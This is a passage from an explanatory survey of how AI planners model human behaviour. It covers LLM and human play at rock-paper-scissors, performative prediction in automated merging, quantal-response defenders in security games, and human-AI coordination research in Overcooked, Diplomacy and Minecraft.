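Language models can now outplay people in some games. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from an existing record of 411 people, who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, or bots. Some bots followed a fixed rule, such as playing, nine times in ten, whatever beats the opponent's last move. Others used patterns in the opponent's moves to predict the next one and played to beat it. Four language models then played the same bots under the same rules.

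Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the fixed-rule bots, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of the games, people won about as often as these models. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on. Nobody exploited the most complex of the fixed-rule bots.

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program to improve its score. A program scored well if it was simple and predicted a player's moves accurately. They ran AlphaEvolve separately for people and for each language model, then compared the resulting programs.

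The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models count how often each move follows each other move, and the one for GPT 5.1 keeps an even larger table. Suppose a bot cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Simple counts would show only that it plays each move a third of the time, but the larger tables would soon show that paper always follows rock. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, because a player could produce the same moves in some other way.

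None of this tests whether language models understand people, because the models neither played against people nor predicted what they would do. A player can learn to beat a bot that keeps one rule for 300 rounds by counting its past moves. A person may change strategy after a few losses, and a self-driving car has only one interaction with the driver in the next lane. Both the models and the people generally won less often against the bots that adapted to their opponents.

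The programs show that language models are poor substitutes for human players. The program evolved for people predicted the models' moves significantly worse than the programs evolved for the models did, and the models' programs were similarly worse at predicting people. An automated car tested against drivers simulated by a language model might learn to handle drivers who notice its habits much sooner than real drivers do.

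### How people play against machines

People can be just as wrong when they predict language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against the students and 23 against the language models. The share who guessed 0 was 4 percent against the students and 15 percent against the language models.

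Eleven students guessed 0 against the models. Six said they did so because the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize, although any number would work if everyone chose it. Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had chosen 50, which is where a level-1 player starts reasoning and is well above what most people guess.

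The students' mistake did them no harm in this game, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who guess 50. Even a guess of 0 would win, because the winning number would be 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. In the merge, a driver who wrongly expects the car to stop could cause a crash.

The evidence that people guess lower against language models is weaker than it looks from the averages. The students always played against each other first, so they may have improved with practice. In one of the four sessions, this game against other students was the first task. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left that session out, the difference fell from 6 points to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The increase in guesses of 0 was more robust, but only marginally significant. Guessing lower against language models does fit Agranov and colleagues' finding that people take more steps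 of reasoning against opponents they consider sophisticated.

It may also soon be out of date. Four of the five models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested later in 2024 usually guessed well below 50, so the students would have been less wrong about them. People's beliefs about AI will keep changing as language models change, and a model of human behaviour that depends on those beliefs will need new data.

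People may treat a machine differently from a person even when they predict its behaviour correctly. In *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played cooperation games with either another person or an AI agent. The participants expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people, but they cooperated less with the agents than with people. They also took advantage of the agents' cooperation more often and felt less guilty about doing so. Making the machine more trustworthy would not solve this problem, because the participants already trusted it to cooperate.

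For the merging car, this could matter more than how many steps ahead the driver thinks. People let others in partly out of courtesy, and a driver may feel less of it towards an empty car. Suppose the probability of yielding, p, is 0.97 in recordings of human drivers merging in front of each other, but drivers yield to automated cars only 93 percent of the time. The car will then merge when waiting would be better on average, even if its human model perfectly describes how people treat each other.

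### When acting on a prediction changes it

Collecting new data from automated merges would correct that error, but only until drivers learn how the car behaves. Wang and colleagues' players took longer than the best language models to work out how the simpler bots played, but they eventually did. Drivers who meet the same kind of car every day have enough time to learn that it always backs off when they close the gap, or that it never does.

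Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, but they let the distribution depend on the model in use. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ.

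Suppose, for example, that somebody publishes a forecast of the average guess in the guessing game and all the players believe it. If the forecast is 36.7, everyone guesses two thirds of that, and the average is 24.5. If the next forecast is 24.5, the average falls to 16.3. The only forecast that comes true once everyone has read it is 0, the Nash equilibrium. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces.

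In this example, updating the forecast after every round leads towards the stable point, because a change in the forecast changes the average by only two thirds as much. With a fraction of 4/3 instead, each round would move the average further from 0, until the guesses reached the upper limit of 100. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if people's behaviour changes little enough when the model changes, and if the measure of the model's error meets certain mathematical conditions.

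The merging car may not meet these conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers become less willing to yield the more often the car merges. If it merges at a share m of its opportunities, then

p = 0.97 − 0.03m.

The engineers first measure p with a few test merges and get 0.97. That is above the threshold of 0.952, so the car starts merging every time. Drivers get used to this, and p falls to 0.94. The engineers update the model and the car stops merging, so drivers relax and p returns to 0.97. Each estimate is accurate when the engineers make it and becomes wrong once the car acts on it. Retraining never converges because a small change in the estimate makes the car switch between always merging and never merging.

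There is a stable policy between these extremes. If the car merges at about 59 percent of its opportunities, p is 0.952, merging is worth exactly as much as waiting, and the car has no reason to change. But it also gains nothing on average. Its average payoff per opportunity is

m × (21p − 20) = m × (0.37 − 0.63m),

which is highest when m is about 0.29. The car then gains about 0.05 per opportunity, because drivers who rarely have to give way are more willing to do so. Perdomo and colleagues call this second kind of solution *performatively optimal*. It takes account of how the model changes people's behaviour, whereas a stable model is only the best response to behaviour that it has already changed.

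To find the best policy, the engineers need to know the 0.03 in the formula for p, which measures how strongly drivers react to the car's habits. They can't estimate it from recordings of human drivers or from data on a car that always drives the same way. They would have to vary how often the car merges, give drivers time to adjust, and measure how often drivers yield under each policy.

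## How does a planner use a model of human error?

Whether a prediction of the driver's reaction comes from a formula, a neural network or a language model, an automated car can use it in the same way. For each action it could take, the car

1. works out what each possible reaction would be worth to the person,
2. converts those values into probabilities with the human model,
3. averages its own payoff over the reactions, using those probabilities as weights.

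It then takes the action with the highest average. With two actions, as in the merge, this takes one line of arithmetic. Most planners choose from a continuous range of actions, where the best one can be hard to find.

### Why the search can end in the wrong place

Suppose the car can choose how firmly to move over, from a = 0 (waiting) to a = 1 (the full merge), and that all the stakes grow in proportion to a. The car gets +a if the driver yields and −20a if not, and the driver thinks yielding is better by 4a. At λ = 1, the car's expected value is

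a × (21p − 20), where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−4a)).

| Firmness a | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of yielding | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Car's expected value | 0 | −1.16 | −0.75 | 0.00 | +0.62 |

A tentative merge is the worst choice, because the driver has little reason to give way and the car is already at considerable risk.

With quantal response, the planner's payoff varies smoothly with the car's action, because a small change in the action changes the probabilities of the driver's reactions only slightly. If the driver is modelled as a perfect reasoner, a small change can switch the driver abruptly from one reaction to another, which makes the payoff jump. When the payoff is smooth, a computer can search for the best action by repeatedly adjusting the action in the direction that improves the payoff.

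But this curve has two peaks, at 0 and at 1. A search that starts at 0.2 ends at 0, so the car waits, while a search that starts at 0.5 ends at 1. Such a problem is *non-convex*, which means a point can be better than everything near it without being the best overall. The car can check the whole range when it has only one number to choose, but this quickly becomes impossible when there are many.

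### Guarding eight gates

Some of the first tests of this kind of planning on people used *security games*, in which a defender spreads a few guards over several targets and an attacker chooses one target. In these leader–follower games, the defender first sets the probability of guarding each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on the day. Software based on such games helped plan security at Los Angeles airport, and it assumed that attackers always choose the best target.

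If the defender guards target i with probability xᵢ, the attacker's expected payoff there is

Vᵢ = xᵢ × (penalty if caught) + (1 − xᵢ) × (reward if not caught).

The logit formula turns these payoffs into a probability of attack for each target. The defender multiplies each probability by its own expected payoff at that target, adds up the results, and looks for the xᵢ that maximize the total with the guards available. Level-k adds nothing here, because an attacker who can see the defender's strategy doesn't have to guess it.

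In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues developed algorithms for planning against imperfect attackers. They extended the work in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013). Because the problem is non-convex, their program searches from 300 random starting points and keeps the best result. More starting points raise the chance of finding the true optimum but don't guarantee it.

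To test the defence, Yang and colleagues recruited people online to play the attacker in a game with eight gates and three guards. Players saw each gate's reward, penalty and probability of being guarded, and each point was worth a cent. Yang and colleagues estimated λ at 0.55 from a first round in which 80 people each played 35 games. A second group then faced ten defences in each of seven payoff tables. At least 80 people played each game, and they got no feedback until the end.

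The quantal defender was tested against people alongside three main kinds of rival. In six of the seven tables, it did significantly better than a defender designed for a perfect attacker. In all seven, it beat a defender that assumed the attacker would always choose the gate that hurt the defender most. It also beat COBRA, which had previously done best against people, in five tables, with no significant difference in the other two. COBRA assumed that the attacker would choose some gate worth nearly as much to him as the best one, and guarded against the choice among these that would be worst for the defender.

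COBRA's weakness was its sharp cut-off. In one table, an attacker who chose a particular gate gained 1 point if it was unguarded and lost 10 if it was guarded. COBRA's model ruled out attacks on that gate, so the defender guarded it at most 5 percent of the time. About 10 percent of the players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time they found it unguarded. A quantal defender assigns every gate some probability of being attacked.

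The quantal model and the perfect-attacker model both rank gates by expected payoff, so they predict the same gate as the most likely target. Roughly 70 percent of the players attacked a different gate. The quantal defender won because it also prepared for those attacks.

### A defence without a human model

Pita, John and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate a good model of real attackers, because data about them are scarce. Their method, MATCH, described in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), plans for a perfect attacker but limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker makes a mistake. If the attacker chooses a gate that is worse for him than his best option, the defender may lose at most β times what the attacker loses. When β is 1 and the attacker loses 2 points by a mistake, the defender can lose no more than 2.

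A test with 363 people, who played 8,823 games, compared MATCH, with β set to 1, to the quantal defender. On 100 new payoff tables, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 6, and the difference was not significant in the other 52. MATCH also computed its strategies far faster.

The likely reason is that the quantal model described these attackers badly. With λ at 0.75, a statistical test rejected its predicted distribution of attacks in 83 of the 100 tables. Pita and colleagues then took 15 of the tables that MATCH had won and estimated a separate λ for each. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which is almost random choice, to 1.39. With these values, MATCH still won eight of the 15 tables and lost none, so a better λ was not enough to repair the model where it had failed. Because all 15 tables came from MATCH's wins, this doesn't show how a well-tuned quantal defender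 would do in general.

MATCH gains its safety by ignoring how often people make each mistake. In the merge, if a driver refuses to yield, the driver ends up 19 points worse off and the car 21 points worse off than if the driver had yielded. With β at 1, a car that followed MATCH's rule would therefore wait every time, even if only one driver in a million refused. That caution is better suited to a defender who knows little about the attacker than to a car with plenty of data on drivers.

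### What attackers pay attention to

The next study kept the quantal formula and changed the payoffs that went into it. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum:

subjective value = w₁ × (probability of a guard) + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

This is odd as a theory of rational choice, because the probability of being caught should matter more when the penalty is large. But it may be closer to how people compare eight gates on a screen. The researchers estimated the weights at −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from 33 people's choices in ten games.

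Suppose one gate has a reward of 10, a penalty of 1 and a guard half the time, while another has a reward of 1, a penalty of 10 and a guard 5 percent of the time. The expected payoff from attacking is 4.5 at the first gate and 0.45 at the second, so at λ = 0.76 the original model makes an attack on the first about 22 times as likely. Under the weighted sum it is only about 1.3 times as likely, because people are strongly drawn to gates that are rarely guarded. Yang and colleagues had also seen signs of this attraction in two further payoff tables, where more than 10 percent of players attacked the least-guarded gate, at which the defender had a lot to lose. When the researchers added a term for this attraction to the model, the defender guarded those gates more and nobody attacked them.

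In a test on 100 payoff tables, the original model's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 8 percent of the tables, and the weighted version's in 51 percent. Nguyen and colleagues then tested the new defender against MATCH in experiments totalling 547 people and 11,102 games. Each row below covers 22 payoff tables.

| Attackers | New defender better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
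|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They were somewhat more precise than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but far from perfect. A defender that assumed they were perfect did worse than the new defender in all 22 tables, and significantly worse in 19. The weights learned from online workers were still effective against the experts, though less so. In the larger game, the defender improved after the researchers re-estimated its weights from 388 choices.

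Much of the improvement came from knowing what attackers pay attention to, and both methods could use that knowledge. When MATCH also used the weighted sum to measure the attacker's losses, it beat the original MATCH in 11 tables and lost in 3. With β tuned as well, it came close to the new defender, which beat it in 5 tables and lost in 3. These results don't show that predicting people always beats guarding against their mistakes.

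### Learning about one driver

The defender in these experiments used the same parameters for everyone. A car that meets the same driver more than once can do better by revising its estimate of that driver. It starts with a probability for each possible value of λ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new probability of λ ∝ old probability of λ × probability of the observed reaction at that λ.

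Suppose the car gives a probability of 20 percent to λ = 0.5 and 80 percent to λ = 1. At these values the driver yields with probability 0.881 and 0.982, so the overall prediction is

0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.982 = 0.962.

This is above the threshold of 0.952, so the car merges. If the driver refuses, the probability of λ = 0.5 becomes

0.2 × 0.119 / (0.2 × 0.119 + 0.8 × 0.018) = 0.62.

The predicted probability of yielding falls to 0.919, and at the next opportunity the car waits.

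Refusals are much more common at λ = 0.5, so one refusal multiplies the odds of λ = 0.5 by 6.6. Those odds fall by only 10 percent each time the driver yields. The driver would have to yield 13 times in a row before the car would merge again.

The car should use the whole distribution over λ, not just the most likely value. Suppose λ has a 60 percent probability of being 1 and a 40 percent probability of being 0.5. Planning only for λ = 1 gives merging an expected value of 0.62, but averaging over both values gives −0.23.

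All this assumes that the driver's λ stays the same. If it varies with the situation, as it does in laboratory games, the car can give observations less weight as they age.

### Acting in order to learn

After the refusal, the car waits because it predicts that the driver may not yield. While it waits, it gets no evidence of whether the driver would have yielded, so it may never correct a wrong estimate. To avoid this, it can take a small action that reveals something about the driver.

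Suppose, with invented numbers, that one driver in ten is looking at a phone and never yields, and the rest yield with probability 0.982. The overall probability of yielding is 0.884, and merging has an expected value of −1.44. The car can first edge towards the line, at a cost of 0.1. Attentive drivers slow down in response 80 percent of the time, and distracted drivers happen to slow down 5 percent of the time. If the driver slows, the probability that they are attentive rises from 0.90 to 0.993, and merging is now worth +0.48. The driver slows 72.5 percent of the time, and otherwise the car waits, so the plan is worth

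0.725 × 0.48 − 0.1 = 0.25.

Edging over doesn't benefit the car directly, but it makes a worthwhile merge possible. A planner that looks only one move ahead would account for the downside of edging over but not for the merge.

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues built this idea into an automated car's planner in 2016. The car could nudge into a person's lane to test their driving style. In simulation and in a user study, this gave significantly better estimates than passive observation. In related work the same year, the car planned for its effects on other drivers' actions. The researchers modelled those drivers as near-optimal planners with goals learned from recorded driving. At an intersection, the planner had the car back up slightly so that the other driver would go first, although nobody had programmed that signal. A second user study suggested that the car could influence drivers in the intended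 way. A 2018 journal article combined the two lines of work.

### Planning several moves ahead

In a real merge, the car and the driver react to each other several times, so a model has to value an action by everything likely to follow it. Dai, Bae and Isele (2023) did this with quantal level-k drivers in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*. In their model, a level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles, and no driver is above level 2. For each level, they calculate the long-run value of every action in every situation in advance. On the road, the planner only has to put these values into the logit formula with its current estimate of λ.

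The planner keeps a probability for each combination of level and λ. It then simulates many sequences of moves, four steps ahead, using these probabilities to sample the drivers' reactions, and takes the action with the best average result. To save time, it simulates reactions for at most two nearby drivers and assumes everyone else holds their speed.

Four steps may be too few for the benefit of new information to show up in the average, so Dai and colleagues add a bonus for actions expected to reduce uncertainty about the drivers. One of the car's options, moving half a metre towards the next lane, is well suited to reducing that uncertainty. With one other driver, the bonus raised the accuracy of the planner's beliefs from about 81 percent to between 85 and 88 percent. With two, it raised accuracy by about 3 or 4 percentage points. The bonus is only a rough substitute for the calculation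 above, because it also rewards information that would not change what the car does. If the bonus is too large, the car will bother drivers for no practical benefit.

The drivers in this test were programs, half of them set to yield when the car came close. They were deliberately designed not to follow quantal level-k, which makes the test more demanding than one in which the planner's model is exactly right. But the test can't show how real drivers would react to a car that keeps edging towards them.

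*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) applies the same approach to machines that a person and a robot steer together. The robot starts with five candidate human policies, computed in advance. The simplest ignores the robot, and each later one responds to a robot that has adapted to the previous policy. As they steer, the robot repeatedly compares how the machine moved with how it would have moved under each candidate. A candidate's probability falls exponentially with its total error so far. The robot doesn't have to measure the person's input directly, but sensor noise or a poor model of the machine can look like a change in the person's behavior.

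The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all five candidates. In a simulated balancing task, the resulting cost was 40 percent lower than when the robot responded only to the most likely candidate, and 27.5 percent lower than when it averaged its stored responses to the five. The simulated human worked 4 to 8 percent harder, while the robot did much less. These figures come from a single starting position. The new method also recalculates its action at every step, while both alternatives rely on stored policies, so the reduction can't all be attributed to using the full distribution.

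Ascencio Trejo and colleagues tested only simulated humans, who switched among the same five policies that the robot considered. Even then, the robot's estimates could be slow to improve. In a simulation of a robot arm, one human used the third policy 83 percent of the time, but after a minute the robot gave that policy a probability of only 36 percent. A real operator may do something that none of the five policies describes, and the robot would still divide all the probability among those five.

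## Do better models of people improve cooperation?

People can adapt to the habits of a machine they work with, so a machine that models people poorly may still be a tolerable partner. For the same reason, a more accurate model won't necessarily make it a better one. Researchers have tested this mostly in cooperative games, where a person and an AI agent share one score.

### Why agents fail after training with copies of themselves

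Researchers usually train game-playing agents by *self-play*, in which an agent plays with copies of itself and gradually changes its behaviour to raise its score. Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the fact that people play worse than the copies does little harm, because an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent.

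In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to contrast this with competition. In the competitive game, the agent makes the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and the opponent's mistake gives it 7. In the cooperative game, the agent makes the move that leads to 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

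Agents trained with copies of themselves also settle on conventions that others don't share. Two cooks who meet in a narrow kitchen can pass each other on the left or the right. Both work equally well, so self-play settles on one by chance. If it settles on the right, the agent stops meeting partners who go left and never learns how to respond to them. It always gets past its copies, but it gets stuck in half of its encounters with people who go left half the time. Its training scores don't show this. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

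### Training with a cloned human

Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version of Overcooked that most later studies use. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 shared points. In each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and trained a behaviour-cloning model on half of the recordings. They then trained a new agent, by trial and error, to score as highly as possible with this clone as its partner.

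Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. One agent had trained through self-play, one came from a small population of agents that had trained together, and one had trained with the clone. The clone-trained agent got the highest average score in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent was statistically significant. In some kitchens, people scored significantly more with it than with another person.

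The self-play agent failed in predictable ways. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only one and waited there for soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it kept going round in one direction, repeatedly colliding with people until they gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and often let the person choose the direction.

The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, where a second clone stood in for the person. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned the self-play agent's quirks and worked around them, which a clone can't do. They also excluded 41 games from the analysis after finding that many participants had ignored the task and got in the agent's way, perhaps to see what would break it. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The exclusion matters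 in practice because people often behave less cooperatively towards machines than towards each other, and recordings of two people cooking together contain little of this behaviour.

The clone's accuracy seems to have mattered, since the agent did less well in the two kitchens where the clone imitated people badly. A planner that relies on precise predictions can even do worse with a nearly correct human model than with none. Carroll and colleagues tried a planner that treated the clone's most likely action as certain. It did well in simulation when it had an exact model of its partner, but when the partner was a slightly different clone, the two got stuck in loops that could last for the rest of the game.

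### Training without human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result but thought it unlikely. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it sees a wider range of situations. That variety could explain the result whether or not the clone resembles a person.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues made a strong case for it in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start, so that the agents could arrive at different conventions. They kept three versions of each agent: one untrained, one that had reached half of its final score, and one fully trained. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all 96. This method, which they called *fictitious co-play*, used no recordings of people.

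In the test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by the various methods. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a clone. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner, although their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

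The agent needed practice with less skilled partners who make mistakes, not just with partners trained from different random starts. With a cloned human as its partner, the new agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per game. A version that had trained only with fully trained partners averaged 4.7, and it also did significantly worse with real people. An untrained or half-trained agent is a crude stand-in for a person with limited skill, because its mistakes come from unfinished learning and aren't fitted to human behaviour. But it does things that people do and expert agents don't, such as standing still for long stretches.

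The comparison put the clone at a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, trained the clone on half of the data, and compared this single clone with 96 artificial partners. Their result shows that a varied population can beat one clone built from little data, but not that resemblance to people is useless. They suggested that a population with both variety and human-like play might do better still.

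### Was it variety or realism?

Most of the later work has looked for better kinds of variety. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with scripted partners that do only part of the job. One of these partners serves soup but never fetches onions, so the agent has to fetch them. *PopGen*'s own agent put about five onions per game in the pot. A self-play agent put in none and did almost nothing else. The fictitious co-play agent focused on plating soup, and did little when its partner had already taken that job. Apparently, agents that start from different random points can still divide the work in much the same way, and an agent that trains with them doesn't learn to take over whichever job is free.

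Training can also vary the kitchens. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, but suggested that an agent for arbitrary kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, closer to people's. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) follows this suggestion with an agent trained with varied partners in computer-generated kitchens, which did not include the five standard ones. The paper reports that, in tests on two of the standard kitchens, this agent cooperated better with people than rivals trained separately on each standard kitchen.

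*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that an agent trained with varied, suboptimal partners cooperated well with people in a 40-person test. Scores were still generally lower with people than with other AI agents, which the paper attributes to participants' varying experience with the game Overcooked.

A high score in Overcooked doesn't always mean good cooperation, because in some kitchens one cook can make and deliver soup alone. A fast agent can raise the score there while ignoring its partner. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) therefore chose kitchens where a team can score well only if both cooks contribute. Results from these kitchens are better evidence of how much understanding a partner helps.

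These newer studies strengthen the case against self-play, but they mainly compare one kind of variety with another. Testing whether realism also helps would require comparing a varied population of artificial partners with an equally varied population of human-like ones.

### What people think the machine is doing

People watch an AI agent, guess what it is trying to do and adjust, but a model that clones a person's behaviour usually treats the agent as part of the environment. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) added this response to the human model.

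In one example, a person and a robot must fetch a fire extinguisher and a hydrant, one each. The hydrant is closer to the person. A robot that expects the person to take the nearest tool will make the long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person reads the robot's movements, the robot can head for the hydrant and the person will go for the extinguisher, which saves time overall.

The model has two layers. A level-0 person moves towards a goal without considering the other player. Yu and colleagues trained a clone to imitate this behaviour. A level-1 person assumes that the other player behaves like the clone and uses Bayes' rule to infer that player's goal from their moves, as the car did to estimate a driver's λ.

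Suppose a person thinks the agent is equally likely to be heading for a star or a triangle. The agent steps upwards, which a player would do with probability 0.6 on the way to the star and 0.3 on the way to the triangle. The person's belief in the star rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and after a second such step to 0.8. If the agent's first step is one a player would take with probability 0.5 on the way to the star and 0.1 on the way to the triangle, the belief reaches 0.83 after that step alone. An agent with this model of the person can therefore choose moves that make its goal obvious.

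The experiments used an 8-by-8 grid. Each player could reach one star and one triangle, and the team scored if both players reached the same shape without colliding. Yu and colleagues first told 190 people which goal to reach and recorded their moves. The clone trained on these recordings predicted 79 percent of moves in held-out data, compared with 45 percent for a model that assumed people take the shortest path.

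300 people watched an agent's moves and guessed its goal. When the agent had not been trained to make its goal clear, they were right 55 to 60 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. They did much better when the agent had been trained to make its goal clear to a level-1 observer, and best when that observer expected clone-like moves instead of perfect ones.

Before the main experiment, Yu and colleagues paired the agents with simulated people. The table gives each team's average score.

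| Simulated person | Self-play agent | Fictitious co-play agent | Clone-trained agent | Belief-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the agent's intentions | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the agent's intentions | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Each kind of person does best with the agent whose human model matches them, so the belief layer would make the agent worse if people didn't try to work out what it was doing. In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents. The belief-trained agent did significantly better than all the others, including the clone-trained one (p < 0.0001), so people in this game evidently respond to what they think the agent is doing. The self-play agent did significantly worse than all the others.

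The clone-trained agent and the fictitious co-play agent did not differ significantly. This is a fairer test of human data than the one by Strouse and colleagues, because this clone had learned from about 136,000 recorded moves. It still predicted 73 percent of people's moves in the main experiment. Training with a good clone helped no more than training with a population of artificial partners until the researchers added people's reactions to the agent.

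The game suits the method unusually well because each player has only two possible goals and the only difficulty is choosing the same one. But the point also applies to merging. If a car's model of other drivers ignores that they infer its intentions from its indicator and its drift towards the line, its planner will assign no benefit to signalling early.

### Planning that stays close to human behaviour

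A clone reproduces typical actions but plans badly. A planner that only maximises payoffs solves that problem but doesn't behave like a person. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two in a method called *piKL*, which searches for high payoffs while penalising departures from the clone.

Write τᵢ for the probability that the clone gives to action i, and Vᵢ for the action's expected payoff. piKL chooses the probabilities πᵢ that maximise

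(π₁V₁ + … + πₙVₙ) − (1/λ) × (π₁ ln(π₁/τ₁) + … + πₙ ln(πₙ/τₙ)).

The second bracket is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (the "KL" in the name). It is zero if π and τ are the same and grows as they move apart. (Jacob and colleagues write λ for the weight of the penalty, so their λ is the inverse of the precision used here.) Because the probabilities must add up to 1, at the maximum a small increase in any πᵢ must have the same effect:

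Vᵢ − (1/λ) × (ln(πᵢ/τᵢ) + 1) = the same constant for every action.

Solving for πᵢ gives

probability of action i = τᵢ exp(λVᵢ) / (τ₁ exp(λV₁) + … + τₙ exp(λVₙ)).

This is the clone's probability multiplied by the exponentiated payoff. At λ = 0 the result is the clone's prediction, and as λ grows it approaches best response. If the clone gives every action the same probability, each τᵢ is 1/n and cancels, leaving the logit formula. Quantal response is therefore the special case in which we know nothing about people's habits. Jacob and colleagues show that their algorithm converges to a quantal response equilibrium if every player starts from equal probabilities.

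If the merging driver thinks yielding is better by 4 and λ = 0.5, the logit formula gives a 0.881 probability of yielding. If a clone trained on recordings predicts that drivers at this kind of spot yield 70 percent of the time, the odds of yielding become (0.7/0.3) × exp(2), or about 17 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.945.

The clone also removes the problem of duplicate actions. If an engineer splits "fail to yield" into three equally bad versions, they share the clone's 30 percent and the answer stays at 0.945. But the recorded drivers were responding to payoffs, so the clone already includes part of the payoffs' effect. An engineer who adds the clone but keeps a λ estimated without it will count that part twice.

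In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard search method that has almost the same effect. A clone of chess players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2 percent of their moves without search and 54.3 percent with it. For players rated around 1100, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points. Stronger players plan further ahead, so a clone without planning leaves out more of what they do. In Go, search raised accuracy from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. The gains in prediction were small, but the versions with search also won more than 85 percent of their games against the plain clones.

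The largest test was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances and all move at once. In a version without negotiation, piKL with a strong pull towards the clone predicted people's moves as well as the clone did, and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against six clones. With a weaker pull, it was about 5 percent stronger than search without a clone and about 6 percent more accurate at predicting people's moves. Staying close to human behaviour made the program play slightly better, presumably because its plans depended on other players whose policies came from human games. The opponents in these matches were programs rather than people.

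In 2022, Meta's Cicero applied the approach to full Diplomacy, where players negotiate in writing. It used a version of piKL to predict the other players and choose its moves, and a language model to write its messages. Cicero competed successfully with people in an online league, but it is hard to tell how much of its success came from its human model rather than its planning and messages.

piKL can also supply the mixture of variety and realism that Strouse and colleagues had suggested. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) varies the strength of the pull towards the clone to get human-like players of different skill, then trains an agent to be a good partner for all of them. It keeps the agent itself close to the clone too, so that it doesn't drift away from human conventions.

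### A building assistant

In Overcooked, the agent knows the team's goal, but an assistant often has to infer the goal from what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the building game Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts to build it. The assistant doesn't see the blueprint, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The two share a score that goes up for each correct change and down for each wrong one.

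A standard trial-and-error method produced an assistant that barely helped. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success when they separated prediction from action. In their assistant, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The assistant learns to choose actions by using these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

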